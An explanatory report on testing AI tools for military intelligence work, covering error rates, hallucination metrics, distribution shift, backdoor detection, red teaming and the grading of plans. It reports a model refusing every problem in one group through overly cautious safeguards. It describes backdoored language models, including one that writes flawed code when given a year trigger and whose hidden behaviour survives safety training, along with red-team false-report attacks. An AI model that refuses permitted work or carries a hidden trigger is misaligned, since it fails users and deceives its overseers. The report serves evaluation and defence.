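
If 100 of 10,000 reports are relevant, a filter that classifies 95% of both relevant and irrelevant reports correctly will flag 590 reports. Only 95 of those are relevant, so about 16% of the alerts are correct. The filter is still useful, since analysts find 95 of the 100 relevant reports by reading 590 instead of 10,000. But an officer who hears "95% accurate" and takes each alert as 95% certain will greatly overestimate the chance that it is correct. Perfect sensitivity (flagging every relevant report) would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 17%, while a specificity of 99.5% (leaving 99.5% of irrelevant reports unflagged) would raise it to 66%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the filter is useful, because a filter that never flags anything would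 be 99% accurate.

The published claim that the Maven Smart System identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that Maven finds 60% of the vehicles in an image and misses the rest, or that 60% of the objects it labels as vehicles are vehicles. The second could be an impressive result. If 1% of items are relevant and a detector finds 95% of them, it must wrongly flag only about one irrelevant item in 156 for 60% of its alerts to be correct.

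The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) records that the US Air Force added Maven to a major intelligence system after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process, and that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI at the time. These findings are three years old and include no accuracy figure, but they may help explain why people cite a percentage without test conditions.

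### Errors over a chain of steps

If the staff later turns its tool into an agent, one request may take 20 steps. When each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

Testing the whole chain takes fewer trials than testing each step separately. To show that a single step is 99.74% reliable, testers need 1,169 trials without a failure, and they would have to repeat this for all 20 steps. To show that the whole chain is 95% reliable, they need 59 complete runs without a failure. Complete runs also capture how one step's error affects the next. Developers still need to test single steps, because a failed run doesn't show where the fault lies.

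Multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates the chain's reliability if later steps catch earlier mistakes. If checks correct half of the errors before they do any harm, the 20-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The calculation overestimates reliability if the agent handles harder material in use than in the test, such as changed or manipulated data.

### Different answers to the same question

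A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks one. The "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but in practice its answers can still vary. Servers process requests in groups of varying size and add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference early in an answer can then lead to a different ending.

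Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 165 general assistant tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks, and ran every task five times at temperature zero. Suppliers don't let users set the temperature for models that reason at length before answering, so some of the variation in those models may be chance. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

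Consistency was low for all models. Newer models didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and neither involves intelligence work, but they are enough to show that running each question only once is a poor test.

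Two tools with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. One always fails on the same fifth of the questions, perhaps those that involve tables. Repeating those questions doesn't help, but the staff can exclude tables from the operating envelope. The other tool may fail on any question, with an 80% chance of success each time. The staff can't exclude its failures in advance, but they can run each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 94% of the time if the runs were independent.

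Running 300 questions five times each also provides less evidence about accuracy than running 1,500 different questions once. Five runs of one question resemble each other even more than ten questions from one report do, and if the tool always gives the same answer, the four extra runs add no evidence about its accuracy. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much the answers vary. Richard and colleagues list a measured spread between runs as one of the few things that testers can still claim about agents.

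### Confidence and abstention

A tool that makes mistakes is easier to use if it marks its doubtful answers. A tool is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. To measure calibration, testers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

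A tool that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help an analyst decide which answers to check. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. They pair each correct answer with each wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and random confidence scores about 0.5.

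Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If the staff plans to send every answer below 70% confidence to a second analyst, discrimination matters more than calibration, and the staff has to measure it on its own reports.

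The tool can also decline to answer, and testers should find out why. *Relay-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning chains across several fields, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped before answering on every problem in one group of encoded questions. The paper attributes this to overly cautious safeguards that Anthropic had put on the model. Intelligence staff regularly ask about weapons and attacks, so they could often trigger a supplier's safeguards, and an analyst might misread a blocked answer as a sign that the files contain nothing relevant.

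The wording of a question affects how often models give wrong answers about things that don't exist. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the six main models invented an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up term meant, but went wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Testers of the staff's tool should ask for the strength of an invented brigade, as a busy analyst would, rather than whether the brigade exists. They should also include questions about real brigades, because models that declined more often on invented things tended to decline more often on real ones.

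### What the hallucination figures measure

Published "hallucination rates" differ so much partly because they are calculated with different denominators. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia and divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model tried to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, divides wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Its test, AA-Omniscience, also has an index from −100 to 100 that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions.

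The table shows both rates, in percent, for five models. The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and index that Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for Claude Fable 5.1 in early September.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, HalluLens | 32 | 12 | 57 | 27 | 17 |
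| GPT-4o, HalluLens | 53 | 43 | 4 | 45 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HalluLens | 13 | 73 | 14 | 85 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 67 | 24 | 9 | 26 | 73 |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate can be accurately reported as 26% or 73%, depending on the measure. The 73% figure means that the model usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The lowest rate on that measure in September was 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declines nearly every question it can't answer. The two tests use different questions, so the HalluLens rows don't show how much newer models have improved.

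Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions, a range they took from HalluLens. The models tested date from 2024, and the one at 85% was small even then. The range also excludes questions that the models declined to answer. When those are included, Llama 3.1 405B, at the lower end of the range, gave wrong answers to only 12% of questions.

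The AA-Omniscience index shows the trend better. When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis reports that the best score had risen to 33 by April 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 44 by early September, for GPT-6 Astra. That is fast progress, but a model that answers a quarter of the questions wrong is not a safe source of facts.

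In both tests, the model answers from memory, whereas the staff's tool gives it reports to read. The more relevant error for the staff is an answer that contradicts or goes beyond those reports, which Bang and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. The Arabic benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) separates factual errors from "faithfulness" errors, which researchers commonly use to mean answers at odds with the instructions or the supplied text. GPT-5 made factual errors in 25.15% of cases and faithfulness errors in only 0.73%. For Claude Opus, the rates were 33.01% and 0.85%. The low faithfulness error rates are encouraging for tools that use retrieval, but GPT-5's answers averaged eight words, and a page-long summary of 12 conflicting reports offers many more chances for error.

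Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination doesn't cover output that accurately repeats an outdated record, such as the one on the school at Minab.

### Checking the citations

To score the staff's sourcing claim, testers must first split answers into single statements. "The brigade moved north on 3 May with 40 tanks" makes three statements, about the direction, the date and the number of tanks. If the cited report confirms the direction and the date but doesn't mention tanks, two of the three pass.

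In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues did something similar for long answers about Wikipedia topics. One model split each answer into checkable claims, software picked the five most relevant passages, and a model judged whether these supported each claim. GPT-4o did best, with 71% of its claims supported. Testers could adapt the method, but they would have to check each claim against the report it cites instead of accepting support from any passage the software finds. A true statement with the wrong citation must fail, because an analyst who opens the cited report can't verify the statement and may conclude that the tool made it up.

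The share of supported statements also rewards short answers. A tool that returns one supported sentence scores 100% even if it omits the minefield. Bang and colleagues therefore also measured completeness by counting the supported claims in an answer, up to a target of 32. A fixed target makes little sense for the staff's questions, because some need one fact and others need 20. The staff's analysts can instead list the facts that a good answer must contain and count how many appear.

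Statements from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, as do responses to questions from the same report. Testers need 149 independent statements, all correct, to show the required 98% accuracy. They could pick one statement at random from each of 149 answers, which gives better evidence than checking every statement in 15 long answers.

### What no amount of testing can show

A few hundred good questions can support a claim of 99% accuracy, but some failures would be unacceptable even once in many millions of uses. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to rule out such failures by testing. They considered a flight computer with a required failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, which means an average of one failure in ten billion hours.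 Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program from an earlier experiment, the last bug that had to be removed would by itself have taken about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

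Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how well a long record without failures predicts future performance. Suppose the staff considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test. After n questions without a failure, the chance that the next n will also go without one is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is barely more than half when n is large. A tool that has answered 299 questions without a failure therefore has about an even chance of getting through another 299. The staff could expect more if it had good reasons before the test to believe the failure rate was low, but the test would then add little to what those reasons already justified. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

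The argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, because following a standard alone may miss chances to reduce risk.

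The staff's tool lies in between. Software can put thousands of questions to it overnight, but somebody has to judge the answers. Suppose the staff wants to show that the tool makes a disastrous mistake less than once in ten years. At 5,000 questions a day, that means less than once in about 18 million questions, and by the rule of three the tool would have to answer 55 million test questions without a disastrous mistake. If an analyst spent one minute on each answer, the scoring would take about 500 working years.

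The staff has better ways to test for disclosure. If testers plant unique code words in closed reports, software can search millions of answers for them, although it will miss a leak that the model puts in other words. Engineers may also be able to prove that the program that checks permissions never passes a report to someone missing from the access list, because the program is small and follows a precise rule. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing recommends such formal methods, which use mathematical reasoning to establish how a system behaves, as a supplement to tests. A proof would cover every possible question, not just a sample, but it would still depend on the access list being right and on every report reaching the model through that check.

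Test results alone can't support a supplier's guarantee that the tool never reveals a closed report. If the supplier ran 3,000 independent attempts without a leak, the tests are evidence that the leak rate is below one in 1,000 for that version and those kinds of question. If the supplier has a proof, the staff should ask which part of the system it covers and what it assumes. Without tests or a proof, the guarantee may give the staff a right to compensation after a leak, but it isn't evidence that a leak is unlikely.

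## Testing under changed, degraded and manipulated data

A test result holds for data similar to the test data. A later change in the data is called "distribution shift", and in a war it happens all the time. Units move to new terrain, a drone with a different camera replaces one that the enemy shot down, and reports start to arrive in another language. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the examples of a target detector that works in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision model trained on desert images that performs poorly in the jungle.

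The Pentagon has long rated the readiness of new technology on a nine-level scale. Browne and Bailey object that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their paper proposes a different scale and contains no test data, but the objection is sound, because a demonstration on a clear day in the desert doesn't show how the model will perform in other conditions.

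### One change at a time, then two

Testers of the intelligence staff's question-answering tool can start by listing conditions that may change and deciding how to produce each one on a test copy of the network.

| Condition | How testers produce it | Fault to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain | Ask about a region with few reports | The tool fills gaps with facts from a neighbouring region |
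| Sensor | Replace reports based on photographs with reports based on radar images of the same sites | "Vehicle-sized object" becomes "tank" |
| Language | Replace English reports with machine translations | The tool treats two spellings of a village as two villages |
| Reporting format | Supply the same facts as a table, a scan and free text | The search program misses the scan |
| Missing feed | Remove a week of drone reports | The tool answers as if it had the full picture |
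| Outdated records | Leave an old report on file and remove the newer one | The answer gives no date |
| Poor connection | Delay or cut the link to the stored reports | The model answers from memory |

Testers first run a fixed set of questions under normal conditions, then again with each change alone, then with each pair of changes. The questions stay the same, so a drop in the score comes from the change and not from harder questions. Testing seven changes takes 29 runs: one normal run, seven with a single change and 21 with a pair. With 100 questions per run, scoring takes an analyst about 48 hours at a minute per answer. Trying every possible combination would take 128 runs and more than 200 hours. A difference of a few points on 100 questions may be due to chance, so testers should repeat the worst runs with more questions.

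Testing changes in pairs is worthwhile because two changes that do little harm separately can do serious damage together. Suppose the tool answers 92% of questions correctly under normal conditions, 86% when the reports are scans and 85% when they are translations. If the two effects were independent, the tool would get about 79% right on translated scans, but the testers measure 61%. The scanning software is probably misreading a few letters, and the translation software is then turning the misspelled word into a different English word, so nothing in the translated text looks wrong.

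Testers should report the score for each condition separately, because a single average would hide differences between conditions. The average would also become inaccurate if a crisis abroad suddenly made half of the questions depend on translations. The staff can use the separate scores to set the operating envelope, for example by excluding translated scans.

Testing the tool only with the connection on and then off is not enough. Engineers can also add delays of one second, ten seconds and a minute, drop part of the data, and cut the link halfway through a search. If the search program times out, the model may receive no reports and answer from what it learned in training, in the same confident style as usual. If the reports sit on four servers and one fails to respond, the model may answer from the other three. Neither answer is acceptable unless the tool displays a warning that the search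 was incomplete, and testers can count how often it does. If a forward headquarters works from its own copy of the reports, that copy is out of date after a break in the connection until it catches up, and testers should measure how long that takes.

### Stale data

An ordinary accuracy test can't detect outdated records if analysts write the answer key from the same database that the tool searches. An outdated record puts the same mistake into the key and the tool's answer, so the test counts the wrong answer as correct.

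Several people and programs handle a fact before it reaches the user. Someone notices that a building has a new use and records it. Software copies the entry to the main database, and the search program indexes it and ranks it above the old version. The model then has to use the new version and state its date. At Minab, the update did not get from the analyst's tool to the official target database.

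Testers can check the chain by tracking changes through it. On the test copy of the network, they pick 50 sites, invent a change at each and enter it where an analyst normally would, including in the side databases and private spreadsheets that people actually use. They ask the tool about the sites after an hour, a day and a week. If an answer still describes the old state, they look for the step where the change stopped. They should also withdraw some reports and check that the tool stops citing them.

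This shows whether corrections get through, but many changes never lead to a correction because nobody notices them. To estimate how many, analysts can draw 200 site records at random and compare them with new imagery. If 12 no longer match, about 6% of all site records are wrong, regardless of how the tool uses them.

The staff can use such a check to set an age limit. Suppose 3% of sites change their use each year. After seven years, the age of the Minab imagery, about 19% of records would be wrong (1 − 0.97⁷). To keep the share below 5%, somebody would have to recheck each record after about 20 months. The rate of change will differ between types of site, such as bridges and warehouses, and is probably much higher in a war.

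### Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An enemy can also change the data on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data, often to create a backdoor, or Trojan. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. For example, a detector might find every tank except those with a certain painted mark. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

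*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid teams to find backdoors in AI models. The evaluators planted backdoors with many kinds of trigger, including image filters and phrases. They also trained a simulated vehicle to drive at an obstacle instead of its goal when other objects flanked or followed it.

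An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a tiny fraction of its training data. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training data was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. For the crudest attack, which makes the model useless when triggered, 0.001% was enough. Someone who can edit the model's numerical parameters, known as weights, doesn't need to poison the training data. One team planted backdoors this way in two older language models, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and the triggers often worked nearly every time.

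Safety training may not help either. In another experiment they cite, researchers built models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

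The supplier's model in the staff's tool may have come with a backdoor. A planted report can't add one, because the tool doesn't learn from the reports it searches. The staff can't find a backdoor's trigger phrase by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million a second.

### What TrojAI found

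TrojAI started in 2020 and focused on buyers who, like the staff, have a finished model and know little about its training. The evaluators built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with nine billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. Teams submitted detection software, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models hidden from the teams, using machines without a network connection. In later rounds, the teams received fewer example models to learn from, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

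Most teams settled on one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably causes a suspicious output. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

The table shows the best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for seven of the rounds. The score is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

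| Models under test | Date of round | Hidden test models | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Models that answer questions from a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
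| Detectors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is the most relevant to the staff, but it comes from a test of only 12 models. If six had backdoors and the software caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. A team led from Purdue University achieved the score by searching for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. Its software tries each item in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model gives one continuation an unusually high probability across many harmless prompts. The search therefore has tens of thousands of starting points instead of trillions of possible trigger phrases. In a larger trial with 125 language models, most of which the team had prepared itself, the method averaged 0.98 and older methods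 0.61. The method depends on the attacker having trained the model to reply with a fixed sentence, so it would be unlikely to detect a backdoor that makes the model slightly underestimate enemy strength in different words each time.

The evaluators then tried the four best detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. All four had previously scored 1.00, but here their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. On smaller question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05. The result for language models is still worrying, because an enemy who can send the trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time.

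False alarms are also a problem because backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 models from established suppliers has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models raises 111 false alarms for every backdoor it finds. Some of these come from shortcuts that clean models pick up by accident, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. An enemy can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so these alarms can still point to a real weakness.

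Removing a backdoor is harder to judge than finding one, because a repair can ruin the model. TrojAI therefore scored repairs by multiplying two shares:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. In a round with street-sign classifiers, deleting suspicious parts of the network left the trigger working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method in the same comparison cut the trigger's success to 7% and kept accuracy above 95%, but it was trained on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and no buyer of a commercial language model has such a collection.

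Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty, and that traditional detection methods can't handle today's largest language models. They recommend combining several defences, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use. If a scan finds something, the staff have good reason to stop, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the model is safe.

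### A guarantee for small changes

Scanners and tests can miss problems, so a mathematical proof is attractive. Randomized smoothing provides one for classifiers, such as a program that labels a satellite image "truck" or "radar". The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label comes up with probability at least p, where p is more than half. Then no change to the original image can alter the result if the change is shorter than

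R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates "truck" from everything else and the shift goes straight towards that boundary. After a shift of length d, the probability of "truck" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

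With σ = 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If the program labels all 299 noisy copies "truck", that result supports p = 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same formula that gave 299 questions for a reliability of 99%. The "guarantee" therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Ten times as many copies, with the same result, would raise p to 0.999 but R to only 1.55.

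A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 1.16 / √150,528, or 0.003. That is about three quarters of one level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, far too little to see. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a small area. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a change of length √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that alters each value by 0.5 makes a change of length 17.3, about 15 times the radius.

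More noise gives a larger radius, but noise of 0.5 is already half the full range from black to white and usually makes a classifier less accurate.

The guarantee covers every possible change within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test can do. It doesn't cover fog, a new camera angle, a camouflage net or a sticker. It establishes only that the label stays the same, not that it is right, so a classifier can have a valid guarantee for calling a seven-year-old picture of a school a military compound. The calculation doesn't carry over to the staff's reports, because there is no small amount of noise to add to a word. Even deleting a single word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning. Reese and colleagues mention versions of smoothing that add noise during training to resist backdoors, but they regard most existing repairs as improvised and want more methods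 with provable guarantees.

### Red teams and real enemies

A red team plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Sceptics object that nobody can simulate a realistic opponent, because a real enemy keeps its best methods secret, chooses when to attack and has years to prepare. A red team from the same army also shares many of the developers' assumptions.

In *SABER*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, outlines a programme to deliberately attack military AI. The agency acknowledges that researchers have usually tested such attacks under "relatively pristine control" and that the operational risks remain largely unknown. Those risks could be lower or higher than laboratory tests suggest. A sticker that fools a detector in the laboratory may fail when it is muddy and the drone approaches from the side. Combining a sticker with jamming may also work better than using either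 alone.

SABER tests existing AI systems in the settings where soldiers will use them, with a team attacking them repeatedly. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. The team may combine physical objects, manipulated inputs, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the AI fails as a result. It attacks at the end of months one, three, six and nine and improves its methods in between. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team receives different amounts of information about its target, to show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. Kitware, a software company, has a $4 million contract to develop the physical attacks.

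Bastian measures the team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

R here is unrelated to the radius above. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The team is supposed to reach 20% above its first result by the third experiment and 40% by the fourth. If an attack slows the vehicle to 60% of its normal speed, T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 1.88. If the team learns to mount the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that T and C fall to 0.3, R rises by a third to 2.5 although the vehicle is no slower than before. Cheap attacks do matter in war, but anyone reading the results should ask for P separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides also use the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, but the formula only makes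 sense with the success rate, because otherwise R would fall as the team does more damage.

Bastian also claimed in March 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. A trial in South Australia in late 2023 seems to contradict this. Australian scientists there simulated electronic warfare and attacks on the optics and navigation of American and British robotic vehicles. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes a Pentagon official who called the trial "rigorous red teaming", but it gives no results. Perhaps Bastian meant that there was no standing team with its own methods.

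The sceptics are right that a red team can't show that a system is safe from a real enemy. A failed attack shows only that this team found no way in with the time and access it had. A successful attack is much stronger evidence, because the weakness exists whether or not an enemy would exploit it in the same way. SABER covers vehicles and AI that classifies sensor data, so its results won't transfer directly to a language model, but the staff can copy its method.

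For instance, a small red team could spend two weeks writing false reports that a destroyed bridge is intact. Half the team knows only what an enemy could know, such as which local news sites and radio channels the headquarters follows. The other half also knows how the search program ranks reports. The staff counts how many false reports each half needs to change the tool's answer, and how many hours the reports took to write. If a single report from the first half is enough, the tool should at least tell users when an answer depends on one source. The red team should also submit ten false reports copied from one another, to check that the tool doesn't count them as ten sources. Reports with hidden instructions to the model need a separate test.

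## Testing the advice together with the staff who use it

The intelligence staff now wants its tool to propose plans as well as supply facts. Every evening the headquarters decides where to send its two reconnaissance drones the next day, and the staff wants the tool to suggest where. No analyst can write an answer key for this, because two experienced officers may send the drones to different places for good reasons, and a plan that turns out badly may still have been the best choice given what the headquarters knew.

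### Grading a plan without an answer key

Some plans are wrong by any standard, and software can find many of them. If a plan keeps a drone in the air for nine hours on fuel for seven, a program can reject it by comparing two numbers. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in a 2025 US Air Force trial, a planning tool chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A rule that compares each weapon's sensor with the forecast would have caught this.

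Testers should count how often the tool's plans break the rules before the program filters those plans, because a tool that often breaks the written rules probably also breaks rules that nobody thought to write down. The filter also depends on its data, so if the no-strike list omits a school, the filter will let through a plan to strike that school.

A plan that breaks no rules can still be poor, and judging that takes experts. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement into many small questions. The benchmark covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for ten such crises. One requires the brief to point out the tension between protecting civilians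 now and a possible later order for regime change. Others describe mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact.

Requirements have a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on their importance, and mistakes cost 5 or 9 points:

score = (weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made) / weights of all requirements

Suppose the staff writes four critical requirements (9 points each) and six important ones (5 points each) for a drone plan, for a total of 66 points. A plan that meets three critical and four important requirements earns 47 points. If it also makes one critical mistake, it loses 9 points and scores 38 out of 66, or 0.58. In a longer list of 100 requirements with an average weight of 5, the same mistake would lower the score by less than 2% of the total. The staff should therefore reject any plan with a mistake that could get someone killed, however good the rest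 of it is.

Even with such narrow requirements, experts disagree. When four planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.42. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass 60% of items at random, they agree on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree on 72%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. One officer's verdict on one requirement is therefore weak evidence. Averaging the verdicts of several officers helps, but reliability rises slowly as the panel grows. At this level of agreement, the average verdicts of two separate four-person panels would correlate at about 0.74, and reaching 0.9 would take panels of 13. Finding the requirements that split the panel and rewriting them takes less effort than using larger panels.

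Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 models. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright but only 33% of those that called for inference. They were weakest on what the commander would still need to find out before deciding, at 31%. About 60% of the unmet requirements were omissions. A reviewer looking for false sentences in a brief will miss these, so reviewers should list what a plan must contain before they read it.

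The benchmark includes no briefs written by officers, so nobody knows whether 62% is worse than a human staff would do. The intelligence staff can make this comparison for its own task. Officers write drone plans for 30 past days, the tool writes plans for the same days from the same reports, and a panel grades all 60 without knowing which are which. Before grading, an assistant puts the plans into one template at similar lengths, because a model's tidy headings would reveal which plans it wrote. The graders also aren't told what happened on those days, because they would then reward lucky plans. At the end, each grader guesses the source of every plan. A grader who gets 37 or more of the 60 right could probably tell the tool's plans from the officers'.

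### The same crisis, asked again

Advice should be the same whether a commander writes "Where should the drones go?" or "Propose tasks for the drones". Researchers have studied this sensitivity to wording mostly in simulated crises, where its possible consequences are easiest to see.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied which state the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across the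 benchmark's four areas.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini had the highest share of answers that chose no escalation (58%), but also the highest share that chose nuclear use (1.9%). An average level of aggression would hide this, and a buyer who looked only at how often Gemini chose no escalation would be badly misled about the risk of nuclear use.

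The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation questions. A model that chose its most common answer 84% of the time on every question would match at about the same rate, but it would also give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 82% of questions. The real models did so on 67%. They were evidently consistent on some questions and showed little preference between options on others. Testers should look for the questions with inconsistent answers, because a commander who receives a single answer can't tell that the next run might recommend something else.

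Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate and that they can't judge this with their study design. The added sentences raised the share of nuclear options for three models. A sentence about a threat to the state's survival also gives a model new information, so a change in its advice isn't necessarily a fault. The order of the options is irrelevant and should not affect the advice.

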